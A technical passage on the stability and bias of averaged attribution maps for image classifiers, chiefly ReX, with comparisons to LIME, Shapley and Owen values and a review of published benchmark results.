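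Rank correlation can mislead when most of the image is irrelevant. Suppose one run on the strip draws the cuts after pixels 2, 5 and 4, as in the earlier table, and another draws them after pixels 4, 2 and 1. Both runs put pixels 3 and 4 alone at the top, so the overlap of the top two is 100%. But the rank correlation is only 0.73, because the runs rank pixels 1 and 6 differently, and those pixels don't matter. Conversely, two maps of the bus could rank nearly all the background the same way and have a high correlation, while one puts the front tyre first and the other the rear tyre.

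Top-k overlap depends on $k$ even when two rankings are unrelated, because they still share a fraction $k/n$ of their top pixels on average, where $n$ is the number of pixels. Unrelated rankings would share a quarter of their top 25% on average, but fewer than one of their top 140 pixels, the size of the ladybird's sufficient set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares attribution maps from retrained models, uses thresholds from 5% to 25% and also notes that overlap rises with the threshold. It therefore makes sense to choose a $k$ close to the size of the set the user cares about, and to report overlap for a larger $k$ as well.

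With a small $k$, however, a slight shift in the top pixels can greatly reduce the overlap. If the top pixels form a square 12 pixels wide, moving the square by 6 pixels halves the overlap, although both maps highlight the same part of the object. Looking at where the two sets of pixels lie will usually show whether this has happened.

Published stability figures for LIME measure something different from the ReX comparison. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed 10 LIME explanations for each of 100 images and measured how well the rankings of the top 10 regions agreed. The agreement was 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 10 runs used the same segmentation, and only the masked images changed. A method can do well on this test and still give a different map when the segment boundaries change. In ReX, a new seed changes the partitions, so the comparison includes their effect.

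With more than two runs, one can average the correlation over all pairs, as Telnoff and colleagues did for LIME. Ten runs give 45 pairs. Averaging makes the estimate steadier, but two runs are usually enough to reveal a serious problem.

### Estimating N from two runs

Two runs also indicate how many more partitions are necessary. Let $r$ be the ordinary correlation between the pixel scores of two runs, each with N partitions. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the correlation between two runs with $cN$ partitions each should be about

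$$\frac{cr}{1+(c-1)r}.$$

Suppose two runs of 20 partitions have a correlation of 0.5. Two runs of 40 should then reach about 0.67, and reaching 0.9 would take 180 partitions per run, nine times the original number. If the correlation between runs of 20 is 0.8 instead, 45 partitions per run are enough to reach 0.9. The formula is only a rough guide because it applies to scores, not ranks, and a few very high scores can dominate it.

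Using one fixed seed for everything makes the results reproducible but hides their dependence on the partitions that seed produced. *Geometric Stability* (2026) shows this dependence in a different setting, with a measure of how a network represents its inputs. The measure averages a score over 30 random partitions of the network's internal features. The study recomputed it for 170 networks with three seeds. One large network came last under all three, with scores of 0.291, 0.287 and 0.297, so 30 partitions were enough to establish its position. But across all 170 networks, a statistical test found a small systematic difference between the seeds.

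The same could happen with ReX if a study used one seed for a thousand images. If every image then received the same starting cuts, their errors would not be independent, and averaging over the images would not remove them. Using a different recorded seed for each image avoids this and keeps the results reproducible.

### Testing the top of the ranking

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) introduces tests that, unlike a comparison of two maps, limit the probability of a wrong result to a level the user chooses, such as 5%. One test works down from the highest score and stops at the first feature whose lead over the rest could be due to chance. Another checks whether the top $K$ features are the right ones, regardless of their order.

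They tried the tests on Shapley values for five datasets with 12 to 30 features, using 30 inputs from each and repeating the calculation 50 times. When they set the error limit at 5%, the error rate never exceeded it for any input. But the tests often verified little of the ranking. On a dataset of German credit applications, they could not verify even the single most important feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. That dataset has only 20 features, so a ranking of 50,000 pixels is unlikely to be much more certain.

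Their approach also gives a formula for the number of samples, which is easy to adapt to partitions. If the difference between two pixels has mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over single partitions, the required number is about

$$N=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{D}\right)^2$$

for a 5% level. For pixels 2 and 3 of the strip, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $D$ is 0.05, which gives 16 partitions. The exact answer was 14, and Hoeffding's bound was 150. A user can estimate both quantities from the maps of a first run, provided the software saves the map from each partition separately.

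The formula assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. Chen and colleagues object that these tests assume normal and independent scores, and that these assumptions rarely hold in practice. Goldwasser and Hooker reply that in their experiments, mild correlation between scores did not raise the error rate above its limit. The normality assumption is more worrying for ReX, where a pixel may get a high score in only one or two of 20 partitions. With so few high scores, the estimate of $\sigma$ is unreliable.

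Testing single pixels is also rarely worthwhile, because neighbours have almost the same score and their order doesn't matter. A more useful test would compare the combined scores of two larger areas, such as the front and rear tyres. Each partition gives one score for each tyre, and the differences can go straight into the formula. The user should choose the areas from the photograph or an earlier run, because choosing them from the peaks of the same map makes the higher-scoring area's lead look larger than it is.

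Goldwasser and Hooker warn against repeating an ordinary test until it gives a significant result, because each repeat adds another chance of a false positive. They offer a sequential test that allows repeated checks, and another procedure that discards the old samples and draws new ones after an inconclusive result. ReX's tutorial more informally suggests adding partitions if the explanation is unsatisfactory, and it accepts the ladybird result partly because the explanation matches what one would expect. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but in an audit it would favour maps that confirm what the user already believes, so it is safer to choose N from a trial run and then draw the final partitions with new seeds.

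## What the average converges to, and what it cannot correct

Drawing more partitions brings the average closer to a fixed map, though that map may not rank the pixels correctly. Averaging removes the dependence on any one draw, but the map still depends on the *partition distribution*, the random rule that determines the shapes, sizes and positions of the regions.

If the rule draws partition $P$ with probability $\Pr(P)$, and pixel $p$ scores $s_P(p)$ under that partition, the average approaches

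$$m(p)=\sum_P \Pr(P)\,s_P(p).$$

As the number of partitions N grows, the average converges to the *expected map*, which doesn't depend on N. Two users with different partition distributions will usually approach different maps, even if each draws a million partitions.

### A blurred copy of the weights

The expected map is easiest to calculate for an additive classifier, in which each visible pixel $q$ adds a fixed amount $w(q)$ to the output. A region's Shapley value is then the sum of its pixels' weights. If the method divides this sum equally among the pixels and doesn't refine the region, every pixel gets the mean weight of its region. Averaged over the partition distribution, the score of pixel $p$ is

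$$m(p)=\sum_q K(p,q)\,w(q).$$

$K(p,q)$ is an average over all partitions, where each partition contributes 1 divided by the size of $p$'s region if $q$ lies in the same region, and 0 otherwise.

For each pixel $p$, the values of $K(p,q)$ add up to 1, because a region of $k$ pixels contributes $1/k$ for each of them. The expected score is therefore a weighted mean of the true weights, and because nearby pixels usually count more than distant ones, the expected scores form a blurred copy of those weights.

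The six-pixel strip with one cut, equally likely in all five places, gives these expected maps:

| Weights | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1: 1 | 0.457 | 0.257 | 0.157 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Pixel 3: 1 | 0.157 | 0.197 | 0.247 | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.090 |
| Pixel 1: 0.6, pixel 3: 1 | 0.431 | 0.351 | 0.341 | 0.234 | 0.154 | 0.090 |

The blur is stronger in the middle. Pixel 1 keeps 46% of its own weight, while pixel 3 keeps 25%. In the last row, pixel 3 has the largest weight, but the blur moves it to third place, behind pixel 2, which has no weight.

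The imbalance is larger in a photograph. Suppose one vertical and one horizontal cut, both at uniformly random positions, divide a 224 by 224 pixel image. A single relevant pixel in the corner then gets about 19 times the expected score it would get in the centre. Refinement reduces this difference, but the example shows how strongly the choice of random rule can affect the limit.

Other ways of assigning scores produce different blurs. If a method copies each region's score to every pixel in it, as LIME does, $K(p,q)$ becomes the probability that $p$ and $q$ share a region. Large regions then have more influence, because the method copies their full score to more pixels.

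In principle, one could undo the blur. The partition distribution is known, so $K$ is too, and for the strip the six equations have a unique solution for the six weights. But solving them would magnify any noise left in the average, and the equations hold only for additive classifiers.

### Averaged histograms

The same effect occurs in histograms. A histogram's shape depends partly on where its bins begin, and with wide bins even the number of peaks can change. Scott (1985), in *Averaged Shifted Histograms*, dealt with this by averaging several histograms of the same data with equal bin widths but different starting points. He developed the method for large data sets, such as satellite measurements of farmland, for which smoother estimates took too long to compute.

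As the number of shifts grows, the average approaches a smooth estimate in which each observation contributes a triangle. The triangle is highest at the observation and falls to zero one bin width away on either side, because two points at distance $d$ share a randomly placed bin of width $h$ with probability $1-d/h$ when $d$ is smaller than $h$.

A randomly shifted grid does the same to an additive classifier's weights. Away from the ends of a long strip, cells of width $h$ give

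$$K(p,q)=\frac{1}{h}\left(1-\frac{|p-q|}{h}\right)$$

for pixels less than $h$ apart, and 0 for all others. Suppose the cells are 32 pixels wide and two equally relevant pixels lie 20 pixels apart. Their triangles overlap so that every pixel between them gets exactly the same expected score as the two relevant ones. If they lie 40 pixels apart, the score halfway between them is still three quarters as high as the peaks. No number of shifts will separate the first pair, whereas narrower cells would.

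Scott's error formula divides the squared bias into two main parts. One comes from the bin edges and shrinks as the inverse square of the number of shifts. The other comes from the smoothing and remains even after infinitely many shifts. In an example with 100 normally distributed observations, the total error of a single histogram was 164% above that of the limiting estimate, and it took 13 shifts to bring the excess below 1%. After that, only a different bin width could change the error much.

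The remaining part grows with the fourth power of the bin width, so halving the width reduces it to a sixteenth. But halving the width also leaves fewer observations in each bin, which doubles the variance. Choosing the region size for images involves a similar tradeoff.

### Linear and smooth classifiers

The blur formula applies directly to LIME when the classifier is linear and the mask colour is fixed. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that a region's coefficient is then the sum of its pixels' contributions, so $w(q)$ is the classifier's weight for pixel $q$ times the difference between the pixel's value and the mask value. With LIME's default masking, the mask value depends on the partition, so $w(q)$ does too, and the formula no longer holds.

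For smooth but nonlinear classifiers, Garreau and Mardaoui suggest that LIME's coefficient for a region is close to the sum of its pixels' *integrated gradients*. A gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. A pixel's integrated gradient is its average gradient along a straight path between the original image and the fully masked one, multiplied by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. If this approximation holds, the average of many LIME maps is approximately a blurred map of integrated gradients.

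The test of this approximation used 1,000 images for each network and compared the five highest-scoring regions under both methods. Overlap was measured as the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. It was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer on small photographs, and 0.71 for a 12-layer network on the same kind of images. For three large networks on ordinary photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with about 0.05 for unrelated lists. The approximation is good for simple networks, but for large ones it misses roughly half of the top regions. It fails completely for a random forest, a classifier built from decision trees, because the forest's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

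Garreau and Mardaoui also prove that LIME's limiting explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their limiting explanations. The Shapley value has the same property, so one can split a classifier into an additive part and a part that depends on combinations of pixels, and explain each part separately. Averaging over partitions blurs the explanation of the additive part. The part that depends on combinations can distort the ranking in other ways.

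### A needed pixel that ranks too low

Suppose the classifier keeps the strip's label only if pixels 1 and 4 are both visible. The only minimal sufficient set is {1, 4}, so exact responsibilities would be 1/2 for these two pixels and 0 for the rest. With one cut and no refinement, the scores are:

| Cut after pixel | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
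| 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Expected score | 0.273 | 0.193 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.118 | 0.078 |

Pixel 2 is irrelevant but outranks pixel 4, which the classifier needs. The cut after pixel 2 causes this error because it puts pixel 2 in a small region with pixel 1, while pixel 4 shares its region's score with three irrelevant pixels. Pixels 2 and 4 tie under every other cut, so the other cuts don't offset the difference. Shapley values divided equally among each region's pixels would give the same table.

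The wrong order appears the first time a partition cuts after pixel 2, and drawing more partitions never corrects it. The probability of at least one such cut in N draws is $1-0.8^N$, so the error becomes more likely as partitions are added, rising from 89% with 10 to 99% with 20.

Copying the region's score to all its pixels would avoid this reversal, because pixels 1 to 4 would then have the same expected score of 0.7. But it would not single out the two pixels that matter either.

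### Changing the random rule

The classifier and the strip stay the same in the next table. Only the partition distribution or the method's steps after the first cut change.

| Random rule | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut, all five places | 0.273 | 0.193 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.118 | 0.078 |
| One cut, only after pixel 3, 4 or 5 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.122 | 0.056 |
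| One cut in all five places, then refinement | 0.306 | 0.179 | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.105 | 0.078 |
| Two cuts, all ten pairs of places | 0.333 | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.217 | 0.100 | 0.046 |

If the cut can fall only after pixel 3, 4 or 5, pixels 1 to 4 tie, which removes both the reversal and pixel 1's lead. No rule that makes a single cut without refinement can put pixel 4 ahead of pixel 2, because pixel 4 doesn't score higher than pixel 2 under any of the five cuts.

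For the third row, the method splits any region that keeps the label on its own, again at a random place, and stops when both parts score the same. This is a simplified form of what ReX does. Pixel 4 moves into second place, but it leads pixel 2 by less than 0.003. By the sample-size formula for two pixels, establishing that order reliably would take about 6,500 partitions. With 20 partitions, the order is little better than chance.

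Two cuts work better than either change. Pixels 1 and 4 then rank clearly above the others, because the extra cut often separates one of them from its irrelevant neighbours. The extra cut also doubles the number of combinations from four to eight. Six one-pixel regions would give the exact answer from 64 combinations, but this is infeasible for a photograph.

ReX's expected map is harder to calculate than any of these, because its refinement also depends on which passing images it keeps. Pruning by area and the rule for equal scores are both part of the procedure, so changing either one changes what the average converges to, even if the starting partitions come from the same distribution.

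### Random groups and the Shapley value

A game theory result about the *Owen value*, which extends the Shapley value to players who belong to groups, seems to offer a solution. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the calculation in two steps. First, each group receives its Shapley value as if it were a single player. The group then divides that value among its members using a second Shapley calculation, rather than sharing it equally.

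*The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance* (2009) proves that the expected Owen value equals the Shapley value if the random groupings come from a symmetric distribution, meaning that swapping the names of any two players leaves all the probabilities the same. *On the relationship between Shapley and Owen values* (López and Saboya, 2009) shows a closely related result, that averaging the Owen value over all groupings with the same group sizes gives the Shapley value.

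A player's Owen value is the average change in output when that player is added, over all orders that keep each group together. Drawing a grouping from a distribution that treats all players alike, then shuffling the groups and the members within each group, makes every order of the players equally likely. The Shapley value is the average over those orders, so averaging Owen values over such groupings gives the Shapley value.

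Image regions break this symmetry because they are contiguous. Take a strip of three pixels that are all necessary for the label, like regions A, B and C in the earlier example of merging, so that each has a Shapley value of 1/3. There are three ways to put two of the pixels into one group:

| Grouping | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
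| {1, 3} and {2} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The mean of all three rows is 1/3 for every pixel. But a single cut can produce only the first two groupings, because pixels 1 and 3 aren't neighbours. The mean of those two rows is 0.375 for pixels 1 and 3 and 0.25 for pixel 2. Pixel 2 gets less credit because it is never in a group by itself, not because the classifier depends on it less.

A symmetric rule would have to scatter each region's pixels over the whole image. For the six-pixel strip that needs pixels 1 and 4, one could split the pixels at random into two groups of three. Even if each group's score is divided equally among its pixels, pixels 1 and 4 then have an expected score of 0.233 each, and the other four have 0.133 each. These aren't Shapley values, which require the second step, but they rank the pixels correctly.

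This remedy is unattractive for real images. Scattered regions produce speckled masked images, which can change a network's output for reasons mostly unrelated to the object. Most pixels would also lie in a different region from their neighbours, so few masked images would show a recognisable part of an object. Contiguous regions avoid these problems, but averaging over them doesn't recover the Shapley value.

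Some image explainers calculate Owen values from a single hierarchy of regions. The Partition Explainer in the SHAP software builds its hierarchy by repeatedly halving rectangles along their longer side. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the image, merging neighbouring areas with similar colours until only one region remains. Each method scores each half of a region twice, once with the other half visible and once with it masked, and averages the two scores. When the calculation stops at a region, its pixels share the score equally.

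The two hierarchies give visibly different maps of the same photograph for the same network. A full calculation to depth $d$ takes on the order of $4^d$ queries. Reducing 224 by 224 pixels to regions of about 12 pixels takes 12 halvings, or roughly 17 million queries. The software therefore splits only the highest-scoring regions until it has used up a fixed budget. Regions it never reaches keep their equal shares.

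Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, agree that the Owen value's effectiveness "critically depends on how feature groups are defined". They argue that neither rectangular grids nor SLIC keeps coarse and fine levels consistent, as a hierarchy requires, and they propose another segmentation. A better hierarchy may well give a better map, but an average over random hierarchies would still depend on the rule that generates them.

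### Extracting a sufficient set

A wrong ranking can still produce a correct explanation. ReX reveals pixels in ranking order until the original label returns, so the resulting set is sufficient however poor the ranking is. Even a random order would work, because the procedure would at worst reveal the complete image, which has the original label by definition. Sufficiency is therefore no evidence that the ranking is good, but a poor ranking tends to make the set larger.

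In the strip that needs pixels 1 and 4, the expected map from one cut ranks pixel 1 first, pixel 2 second, and pixels 3 and 4 tied for third. If the procedure adds one pixel at a time, it returns {1, 2, 4} or {1, 2, 3, 4}, depending on how it breaks the tie. Both sets keep the label, but pixels 1 and 4 alone are enough. With the expected map from two cuts, the procedure returns {1, 4}.

The guarantee can fail in practice because of rounding. According to ReX's *Configuration* page, a set that keeps the label when the classifier processes 64 images at once can sometimes lose it when the classifier processes the same image alone. Small sets often have very low confidence, so a tiny numerical difference can put another class first. ReX has a confidence threshold that makes it continue until the classifier is more confident in the label, but the threshold is off by default. Running the classifier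 on the final set alone checks for this problem and takes only one extra query.

### Why minimality is hard to establish

It seems easy to remove unnecessary pixels afterwards by hiding each pixel of the set in turn and leaving it hidden if the label stays the same. The ladybird's set has 140 pixels, so this would take 140 queries.

It would produce a minimal set if revealing more pixels never made the image lose its label. But with real classifiers, hiding either of two pixels alone may change the label, while hiding both leaves it unchanged. Ruling out every such case would require checking all smaller subsets, and a set of 140 pixels has about $1.4\times10^{42}$ of them.

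Chockler and colleagues prove that testing whether an explanation is minimal is among the hardest problems in the class co-NP, so there is probably no general shortcut. The problem is in co-NP because, once someone has found a smaller sufficient subset, a single query confirms that the original set is not minimal. To show that it is among the hardest problems in that class, they turn any logical formula into a small artificial classifier. The full set of inputs is a minimal explanation for this classifier exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast test for minimality would therefore also determine whether a given formula can be satisfied, which is a well-known hard problem.

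Their earlier paper on multiple explanations called the problem DP-complete, where DP is the class of problems that combine an NP condition with a co-NP condition. That result was for more general causal models, in which one variable can influence another. Masking one pixel doesn't change any other pixel, which simplifies the problem enough to place it in co-NP.

Exact responsibility is no easier to compute. A binary search could find the size of a pixel's smallest explanation by checking at each step whether there is one below a certain size. For 50,176 pixels this takes only about 16 checks, but each check is intractable. ReX therefore has no exact ranking to compare its average with on a normal photograph.

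### The mask value

Every partition normally uses the same mask value, so averaging doesn't reduce the errors that this value causes. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's tests, on a handwritten digit, a linear model's weights were largest in the lower right corner, but one region there was already as black as the mask, so it got a coefficient of zero. A different partition could have grouped those pixels with brighter ones, but the black pixels' own contributions would still have been zero.

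ReX's default mask value is 0. The software applies it after normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each colour channel and rescales the result, so 0 often isn't black. With the usual ImageNet means, it is a medium grey with red, green and blue values of about 124, 116 and 104. A model with different normalisation gets a different colour from the same setting.

When ReX saves a picture of its explanation, it blends the hidden part of the photograph with light grey by default, and another option shows that part as black. Either picture may differ from the image that the classifier received, so feeding the saved picture back into the classifier is not a valid test of the explanation.

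A sufficient set is sufficient only for the mask value used to find it. Chockler and colleagues considered a stricter definition that requires the label to stay the same whatever values the other pixels take, but they say it gives much less intuitive results for images. A more modest check is to test the final set with a few other masks, such as a blurred copy and a different constant colour. If the label changes, the explanation depends on the mask as well as the visible pixels.

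One could also draw a new mask value for each partition and average over both partitions and mask values. The ranking would then depend less on one colour, but the choice of colours would become part of the random rule. Extraction would still have to use one mask value or test several at every step.

### Unnatural masked images

A masked image contains sharp edges and large areas of one colour, which the classifier may never have encountered in training, so its output may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs. Moving the boundaries helps if an edge in a particular place happens to resemble part of an object, but not if the classifier reacts to straight edges or blank areas in general, because they occur under every partition.

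Chockler and colleagues defend masking on the grounds that an image of a partly hidden object is still a valid image. Covering a cat's ear doesn't change the pixels of its eye. This is a good argument that one can mask pixels independently, and photographs of partly hidden objects are common. It is less convincing for the final stage of extraction, where the ladybird's set leaves more than 99% of the image blank, because hardly any ordinary photograph looks like that.

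The difference matters for interpreting surprising explanations. In an example from Chockler and colleagues, ResNet50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket". It gives the same label to two small parts of the image that include the racket, with a confidence of about 0.23 each, and to a part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. Chockler and colleagues regard this as a worrying fact about the model.

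They may be right, since a network trained on many photographs of tennis players could easily associate their clothing with rackets. But the network has to assign some label to a patch of white cloth on a blank background, and a confidence of 0.25 leaves 0.75 for the other classes. Editing the shorts in the full photograph or showing the network other players without rackets would help distinguish the two possibilities, whereas averaging over more partitions would not.

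### Several sufficient sets in one map

The expected map gives each pixel a single number, so it can't show which pixels belong together. Suppose the strip keeps its label if pixels 1 and 2 are visible, or if pixels 5 and 6 are. With one uniformly random cut, the expected scores for pixels 1 to 6 are 0.257, 0.297, 0.247, 0.247, 0.297 and 0.257.

Pixels 2 and 5 rank highest, although they belong to different sufficient sets and together don't preserve the label. Pixels 1 and 6 tie for the next place, and whichever is added first completes one of the sets, so extraction returns three pixels, one of them unnecessary. The four relevant pixels rank above the two irrelevant ones, so the problem comes from extracting one explanation from a map that contains two.

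The number of such sets can be enormous. Chockler and colleagues describe an all-green image and a classifier that requires at least half of the pixels to be green. Every choice of half the pixels is then a minimal sufficient set, so an image with six pixels has 20 of them. A uniform map would be completely accurate here, since all the pixels matter equally, but it would give no reason to reveal one pixel before another.

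In photographs, the different sets often form separate peaks, such as the two tyres of the bus. A search that stays near one peak can avoid mixing the sets, but it has to use more than the order of the scores, because that order alternates between peaks of similar height.

### Combining different methods

Averaging over partitions cannot correct an error that all of them share, but averaging maps from different attribution methods might. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* with ten methods, most of which use the network's gradients. They divided each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and looked for the 20 most important. To measure quality, they replaced those patches with the mean of the data set and checked how well the network still classified the images. A lower score means the patches mattered more.

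| Way of combining the maps | ImageNet photographs | Images of skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Sum of ranks, all methods | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Sum of ranks, selected methods | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The simple average did worse than the best single method on both data sets, which is unsurprising because an average of ten methods includes the poor ones. Combining ranks worked better after Xu and colleagues selected the methods whose rankings fitted a particular model of random error. In this model, there is one true ranking, and other rankings become exponentially less likely the further they are from it.

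Training separate networks on separate parts of the data, to test whether the explanations had to be independent, made no meaningful difference. The improvement depended on how well the rankings fitted the error model. Some of it may come from leaving out poor methods, but the comparison does show that adding more maps isn't always useful.

The true ranking is unknown, so Xu and colleagues measured distances from the combined ranking. This test can detect maps that disagree with the rest, but not an error that all the maps share. In the strip that needs pixels 1 and 4, some of the five maps leave a pair of pixels tied, but no two maps rank a pair in opposite orders. All five agree with their average, which ranks the irrelevant pixel 2 above pixel 4.

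## How well averaged rankings have performed in tests

In tests by its developers, ReX has usually found smaller sufficient pixel sets than competing methods. Averaging may be part of the reason, but ReX also scores and refines its regions differently, and the tests don't measure the effect of each difference separately.

### The 2026 comparison

In the 2026 journal paper, Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three networks. Two of the networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Large, apply small filters across the image, and the third, ViT-B/32, is a transformer that divides the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The photographs came from four collections. ImageNet supplies labels, and VOC2012 and ECSSD also supply outlines that people drew around the objects. For the fourth collection, Photobombing, Chockler and colleagues placed black patches on ImageNet photographs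 where the patches didn't change the label.

Every tool ran with its default settings, which for ReX meant 20 starting partitions. Chockler and colleagues then extracted a sufficient set from each tool's ranking and measured the set's size. The table shows the ImageNet results for ReX and its closest competitors. Grad-CAM is a white-box method that uses gradients to weight the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer.

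| Network and measure | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, size of set | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 10.3% |
| ConvNeXt, size of set | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| ViT, size of set | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% | 33.6% |
| ResNet50, insertion | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| ConvNeXt, insertion | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ViT, insertion | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

For a 224 by 224 image, 3.3% is about 1,670 pixels, roughly half as many as LIME needed. ReX had the smallest average set in all 12 combinations of network and collection. Its set sizes also varied less. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 3.5% of the image for ReX and 9.7% for LIME.

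Comparing methods by set size favors ReX, because its ranking is designed to find small sufficient sets. ReX's search and the extraction step also both test whether a masked image keeps the top label. LIME estimates contributions to the output and gives every pixel in a region the same score, so the extraction step has to reveal those pixels in an order that LIME's scores don't determine. The result is still useful to someone who wants a small sufficient set, but it doesn't show that ReX's scores are more accurate in general.

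The Photobombing test is less closely tied to what ReX is designed to do. With ResNet50, only 2.6% of the average ReX set lay on the added patch, compared with 10.8% for LIME, 12.0% for RISE and 15.0% for Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a LIME-style regression, gives a rough baseline for chance. Its sets covered two thirds of the image, and 8.1% of their pixels lay on the patch, so the patches probably covered about 8% of the image. ReX therefore avoided the patches better than randomly chosen pixels would. LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM did slightly worse than chance. This may be because the patches were often close to the object, where a coarse map easily spills onto them.

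### Where LIME does better

On ViT, LIME had a higher insertion score than ReX in all four collections, although LIME's sufficient sets were larger. LIME also scored higher on Photobombing with ConvNeXt, 0.86 to 0.85. ReX had the highest insertion score in the other seven combinations of model and collection. The paper's claim that ReX is superior on every measure except deletion is therefore too strong.

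Set size and insertion can disagree because set size depends only on the top of the ranking, up to the point where the label returns. Insertion covers the whole ranking and uses the network's confidence, which ReX ignores by default. For ViT, ReX may find the most important pixels but order the rest less well than LIME does.

LIME's sets also lay further inside the human outlines on ECSSD. (The paper's text gives 0.73 for LIME and 0.72 for ReX with ViT, but these figures match the insertion scores. The table of results has 0.55 and 0.53.)

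| Share of the set inside the outline | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSSD, ResNet50 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| ECSSD, ConvNeXt | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| ECSSD, ViT | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| VOC2012, ResNet50 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Chockler and colleagues point out that ReX's smaller sets still contain fewer pixels outside the outline. With ResNet50 on ECSSD, these pixels make up roughly 1.6% of the image for ReX and 3.5% for LIME, estimated by multiplying the average set size by the average share outside the outline.

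The VOC2012 result looks much better for ReX, but it is puzzling. The share inside the outline is about half what it is on ECSSD for LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM, but about the same on both datasets for ReX. ViT and ConvNeXt show a similar pattern, apart from Grad-CAM's poor results on ViT. The paper doesn't explain why only ReX's share doesn't drop. It is worth checking how the evaluation applied the VOC2012 outlines before relying on this lead.

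On a server with a graphics processor, ReX and LIME took about 4 seconds per image to compute a map, RISE took about 10, and Grad-CAM was almost instantaneous. Extraction brought the total to about 6 seconds for ReX and about 4 for Grad-CAM, whose larger sets take longer to extract. Chockler and colleagues conclude that ReX gives up little speed for its quality. But they compared times rather than numbers of queries, so the results don't show which method gets the most information from each query. That matters more when the classifier is slow or each use costs money.

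### The 2021 tests

In the 2021 preprint, Chockler and colleagues used 50 starting partitions and first tested the network for partly hidden objects. When they showed it only the highest-ranked 20% of pixels in each image, it classified 80% of the images correctly, which they describe as 20% better than with DeepCover's ranking.

They also introduced the Photobombing photographs in this preprint. More than 60% of their method's sufficient sets didn't touch the added patch, almost 20% better than RISE, the runner-up.

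DeepCover outperformed the averaged method on ordinary photographs. Each picture in the Roaming Panda collection contains a red panda, which marks the region a good explanation should find. An explanation succeeded if its overlap with the panda was more than half of the total area the two covered. DeepCover succeeded in 76.7% of cases, the averaged method in 72.3%, Extremal in 70.7%, and RISE in 55.8%. Chockler and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one configuration, which might be overfitted. The software and the definition of responsibility have changed since then, so these results are little evidence of how the current version of ReX performs.

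### Several explanations from one map

*MultEx* is an extension of ReX for images with more than one sufficient pixel set. Chockler and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ECAI, a European conference on artificial intelligence. MultEx computes the averaged map as usual, with 20 starting partitions, and then searches it in four steps:

1. **Place a circle.** MultEx puts a circle at a random position and masks everything outside it.
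2. **Enlarge or move it.** If the label doesn't return, the circle grows several times. If that fails, the circle returns to its original size and moves towards an area with higher average responsibility.
3. **Extract.** Once the label returns, MultEx reveals the pixels inside the circle in ranking order and stops when they are sufficient.
4. **Separate.** After several searches, MultEx keeps the largest collection of sets that don't overlap more than the user allows.

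The circle keeps each search near one peak. The test compared this method with SAG, which looks for sufficient combinations of cells in a fixed 7 by 7 grid. Both methods had to find non-overlapping sets that retained at least 90% of the network's original confidence. The table gives the share of roughly 3,920 ImageNet photographs for which each method found at least two such sets.

| Network | MultEx | SAG | MultEx without the confidence threshold |
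|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 48% | 30% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt | 13% | 28% | 98% |
| ViT | 5% | 10% | 31% |

MultEx found several sets more often than SAG with ResNet50, but less often with the other two networks. The main text nevertheless says that the other networks follow the same pattern as ResNet50, and only the appendix notes that SAG sometimes finds more. Some of SAG's sets explain a label other than the network's top choice, but this can't account for its lead on ConvNeXt, where 3,891 of the 3,923 explanations whose positions the paper lists were for the top label.

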